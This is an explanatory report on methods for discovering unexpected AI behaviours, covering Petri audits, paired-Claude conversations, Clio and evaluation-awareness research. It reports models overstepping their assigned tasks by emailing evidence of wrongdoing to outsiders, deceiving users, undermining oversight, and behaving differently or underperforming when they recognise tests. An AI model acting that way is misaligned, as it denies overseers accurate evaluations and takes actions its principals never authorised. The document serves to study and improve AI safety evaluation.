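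Both methods failed on a model trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never came up in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

### Skill, fragment or noise

An unlabelled pattern may be a skill, part of one, or an artefact of the method. Strengthening it shows whether it affects behaviour, and repeating the analysis shows whether it is stable. Neither check shows that the pattern is a skill. The sandwich recipe, for example, was a clear effect, but it came from the model's tendency to refuse.

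How broad a pattern researchers find also depends on the method. When Kempf and colleagues compared the Gemini versions, the language model wrote that one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The sparse autoencoder led them to describe the same change as more frequent use of the "|" and "-" characters, which draw the lines of a table. Someone who saw only the second description might think the extra characters were the whole change. For a skill that nobody has named, there would be no word like "table" to connect such details.

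Most of these studies use a language model to write the labels, which makes unfamiliar skills harder to find. The labelling model reads the passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common, in words it learned from people. Jiralerspong and Bricken's program labelled one feature "OpenAI", although strengthening it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. That label was easy to correct, but a feature with no human equivalent would probably get the nearest familiar label, or one so poor that the feature looked like noise.

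Selecting features by their labels adds to the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested only features whose labels sounded concerning. This saves a lot of work, but it would miss a dangerous skill whose feature had a dull or meaningless label.

Schut and colleagues' first filter avoids this because it uses no words, testing only whether another network can learn from a pattern. A similar test for language models might involve training a weaker model on texts that share an unlabelled feature and checking which tasks it improves on. Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to other systems but did not try it. Extending it to language would be harder because AlphaZero has a single aim and its search supplies a better and a worse line for every position, while a language model has no such built-in standard for most of what it writes.

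Tools that read a model's internal activity don't always help more than reading its transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find out what caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict how the edits would change the model's answers. Agents with activity-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

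## Open-ended audits and unscripted conversations

Researchers can find an unexpected skill in a transcript only if the model had a chance to use it. Benchmarks rarely give it that chance, because every question calls for a particular kind of answer. Some researchers therefore constrain the model as little as they can and watch what it does.

### From a seed to a score

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this work. An audit has five steps:

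1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. One of the built-in seeds, for example, concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
2. A language model called the auditor makes a plan and invents the setting. It writes standing instructions for the model under test, called the target, and makes up tools for it to use.
3. The auditor talks to the target, playing the user and faking the results whenever the target uses a tool. If the target opens an inbox, the auditor writes the emails. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
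4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for several dozen kinds of behaviour, quoting the passages that support each score.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

An audit can take only minutes of the researcher's time. The auditor can change course in the middle of a conversation, unlike a model that invents tests with a fixed task and scoring rule.

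Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. Some of the models deceived users, undermined oversight or cooperated with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. This ranking deserves caution because Anthropic makes both Claude and the test, and Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested.

The most detailed finding was about whistleblowing. The auditor gave the target a routine job at an invented company, such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Several models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then varied the scenario one element at a time. Models reported much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the company's leaders were not involved. But some models also tried to report companies for dumping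 clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

### Where the names come back

A Petri audit scores an open-ended conversation on predefined dimensions. Anthropic's *Scorer*, a page of Petri's documentation, lists 36 default dimensions, including flattery, blackmail and broken tool use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which documents the current version, lists 38.

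A few scoring dimensions are deliberately vague. One covers anything that warrants attention "for any reason", and another covers taking the conversation in bizarre directions. An unnamed behaviour could score highly on these, but only if the judge notices something odd, and a new skill may look like ordinary competence.

Most of the dimensions also concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Researchers can use Petri to test an ability they already have in mind. For example, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* gives a one-line seed for testing whether the target can infer its training cutoff date.

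An audit that simulates the user can miss a model's ability to recognise who wrote a text. GPT-4's base model could name Drexler as the author because he had written the draft. In a Petri audit, the auditor model writes the user's messages, so there may be no human author to recognise.

### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic described a much less structured experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", with no user, task or auditor.

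In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most of the conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to drift towards, and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

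Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Word or emoji | Share of conversations | Average uses | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 96 | 553 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 54 | 342 |
| "love" | 95% | 53 | 411 |
| Spiral emoji | 16.5% | 15 | 2,725 |

One strange transcript distorts the average in the last row. An average of 15 spirals over 200 conversations is about 3,000 in total, and 2,725 of them came from a single conversation. The figures for "consciousness" are much better evidence of a general pattern.

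Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, who worked on these experiments at Anthropic, had seen similar transcripts online but assumed that people got them by careful prompting. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, they recall being surprised to find the pattern in ordinary experiments. Fish had set up many open-ended conversations and a program to sort them by topic and mood, and he spent a "surreal night" reading the results.

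An ordinary test would have been unlikely to reveal this. It would have given the model a task and scored the answer, often after a single reply, whereas the drift takes many turns. Bowman favours an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which two copies of a model amplify a slight tendency towards warmth and curiosity by reflecting it back at each other. If each reply were 10% warmer than the last, the warmth after 30 replies would have grown by a factor of

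$$1.1^{30}\approx 17$$

A single reply would show almost nothing. But simple amplification doesn't explain why the conversations calm down and end in near silence instead of growing more excited. Fish acknowledges this and says Anthropic doesn't know why the conversations settle on this theme rather than others.

The pattern also appeared in tests where nobody had planned to look for spirituality. In about 13% of Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Opus 4 entered the same state within 50 turns, even when it had a specific and sometimes harmful task. In one case, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour and the model wrote about a gateless gate. By October, Petri's default dimensions included unprompted gratitude and "spirituality or extreme awe", so later audits could score such behaviour routinely.

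Anthropic has since repeated the experiment, and *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes the results for seven models, with 200 conversations each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. Opus 4's 35% is hard to compare with the original 90–100%, because the prompts differed and a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it.

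### Sorting real conversations

Researchers can also study how millions of people use a model for their own purposes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this without having staff read the conversations.

A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A program turns each answer into a point $x_i$, with similar answers close together. It then places a fixed number of centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre, $c_{(i)}$, so as to make this total small:

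$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-c_{(i)}\rVert^2$$

Another model reads samples from each group and writes a title for it. Finally, the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so analysts can explore the uses without having to list them beforehand.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Sorting 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

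Clio found thousands of groups in a million real conversations. In some, people had Claude run their fantasy role-playing games, and in others they modelled traffic flow. Clio also found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of those conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they revealed a spam operation that a test of single conversations could not have caught.

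Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. To protect privacy, Clio normally drops small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of its privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the limit. At that limit, a behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a million, too few to be kept. Anthropic lifts the limit for safety investigations, but Clio still assigns every conversation to a group, so an unusual one can end up among ordinary ones.

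What Clio can find also depends on the opening question it is given. If the question is what task the user wanted, Clio groups conversations by what users requested rather than by the skills the model showed. A conversation in which GPT-4 had named Drexler as the author would probably have gone under "writing assistance". Anthropic had to decide to look for emotions in 250,000 early conversations with Claude Opus 4 before it could find apparent distress in 0.55% of them and extreme happiness in 0.71%.

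### Abilities and tendencies

Most of these findings are about tendencies rather than skills. Claude could surely write about cosmic unity before anyone connected two copies of it, but researchers discovered that it would do so unprompted. Whistleblowing requires some skill with email, but nobody doubted that the models had it. Clio mainly shows what people want from a model. If people keep coming back for help with traffic models, that suggests the help is useful, but researchers would still need to check the answers.

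The main ability found this way is recognising a test. This ability is separate from a model's tendency to mention the test and its tendency to behave differently because of it.

### Recognising a test

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could retrieve a sentence buried in a long text. The model's answer included a comment that someone might have put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A program that checked only for the right sentence would not have recorded the comment.

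The skill falls under "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, which AI safety researchers had long discussed. Later in 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a benchmark that included a test in which models had to tell evaluations from real use in short extracts. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues published a dedicated test with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

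Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, dated September, improved on this measurement. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ points to a test and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is the average over the $K$ questions:

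$$P(\text{eval})=\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_K}{K}$$

Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. Anthropic's lowest score came from Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so age may not be the only reason for the differences. All twelve are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may well score higher.

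Li and colleagues also found that questions which worked well for one model could be almost useless for another, and that using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. They therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model from a list of 20.

The scores also depended on which model had written the real conversations. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least like tests. Which model wrote the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. A model could therefore seem good or bad at recognising tests partly because of whose transcripts the researchers had used. They applied a correction, which removed some of the bias.

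#### What a model knows without mentioning it

In these experiments, researchers ask the model directly, so they measure whether it can recognise a test, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Researchers can look for spontaneous remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but their frequency varies widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80%. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its own tests, and warns that models may recognise a test without writing it down.

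Two studies from 2026 support that warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with tests in several small open models. Strengthening the pattern made the models mention being tested more often, so it affects what they write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* examines a model built to study awareness that goes unstated, using a marker in its output. Adding a statement that the scenario was a test made the marker more common, while adding a statement that it was not a test almost eliminated the marker. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model that is already in use.

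A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes behaved worse. A good score from a model that recognises the test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. Similarly, in a capability test, a model that deliberately did badly would seem to lack a skill it had.

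#### More realistic audits

A main aim of later versions of Petri was to make audits harder to recognise. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, researchers rewrote implausible seeds and added a program that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages before the target sees them. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. Anthropic expected some reduction in unspoken awareness too, but had no firm evidence of its size.

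The changes hid the opportunities to misbehave so well that some models missed them. Several models took less initiative after the changes, which looked like an improvement until researchers read the transcripts.

In a later experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly. Petri 3.0, also from 2026, has an add-on called Dish that runs audits inside the software a model would use in practice. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent.

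Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that generates many tests of one chosen behaviour. A researcher can use Petri to find something odd and Bloom to measure how often it happens. In another project, Anthropic used Petri to explore a broad range of simulated workplaces before following up by hand.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

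The Code explicitly requires companies that sign it to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It also lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of serious risk. Companies must keep monitoring their models after release. The suggested methods include user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of conversations, which is roughly what Clio does.

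This goes further than a fixed list of dangerous capabilities, but the Code leaves companies a lot of freedom. It doesn't set a minimum number of hours, conversations or testers, and it ties open-ended testing to understanding a systemic risk that the company has already identified. A company could explore how a model might help with cyberattacks and never connect two copies of it to see what they discuss. However, what the company learns from monitoring feeds into its search for new risks, so the list of identified risks can grow.

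The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. This requirement is hard to meet when an auditor improvises.

### The case against odd transcripts

Bowman had seen online transcripts from a project known as "infinite backrooms", in which copies of Claude produced dark prophecies. When he tried to reproduce this with prompts in a similar style, though not the exact originals, he got almost none of it and found the blissful conversations everywhere instead.

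One reply is that a frequency can be reproducible even when a conversation is not. Researchers can check that nearly all of the 200 conversations turn to consciousness, even if no two are the same. Repetition also makes a negative result informative. If a behaviour appears in none of 200 independent conversations, its true rate under those conditions is probably below about 1.5%, because a higher rate would produce at least one case at least 95% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to conversations with different prompts.

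Evaluators also need fewer examples to suspect an ability than to establish a tendency. A single blissful conversation is little evidence of how often Claude behaves that way. But if a model identifies an obscure author from an unpublished draft even once, evaluators have good reason to run a controlled test, even if the model fails the next ten times.

A second objection is that the results depend on the researcher. Fish noticed the pattern because he had sorted the conversations and then read them, and another researcher might have kept only the scores. Petri's results also depend on the seeds people write, which is why Anthropic says the absolute scores are largely arbitrary. Petri 2.0 relies less on any one model because it uses two auditors and three judges from different companies. With 181 seeds, this gives each target 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores. But the judges may still share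 blind spots, so people need to read some of the transcripts.

Readers can also overinterpret a strange transcript. Some people noticed that the blissful conversations resemble descriptions of deep meditation, but Bowman thinks the resemblance is mostly a coincidence. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude described them as showing joyful states that might be a form of wellbeing. Claude's interpretation is weak evidence of what caused the conversations, just as Smallwood's account is weak evidence of how he found walls.

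Even apparently serious misconduct by a model can be ambiguous. In one test, Claude found evidence of terrible wrongdoing, put it in a file and sent it to an email address that was little more than the words "investigative reporter". Bowman points out that models can recognize that real reporters don't have addresses like that. He takes such details as a sign that the model was playing along with a story, which makes the transcript less useful for predicting what it would do in a real office. The best way to check whether it was playing along is to change the story and run the test again, as Anthropic did with the clean water and the sugar.
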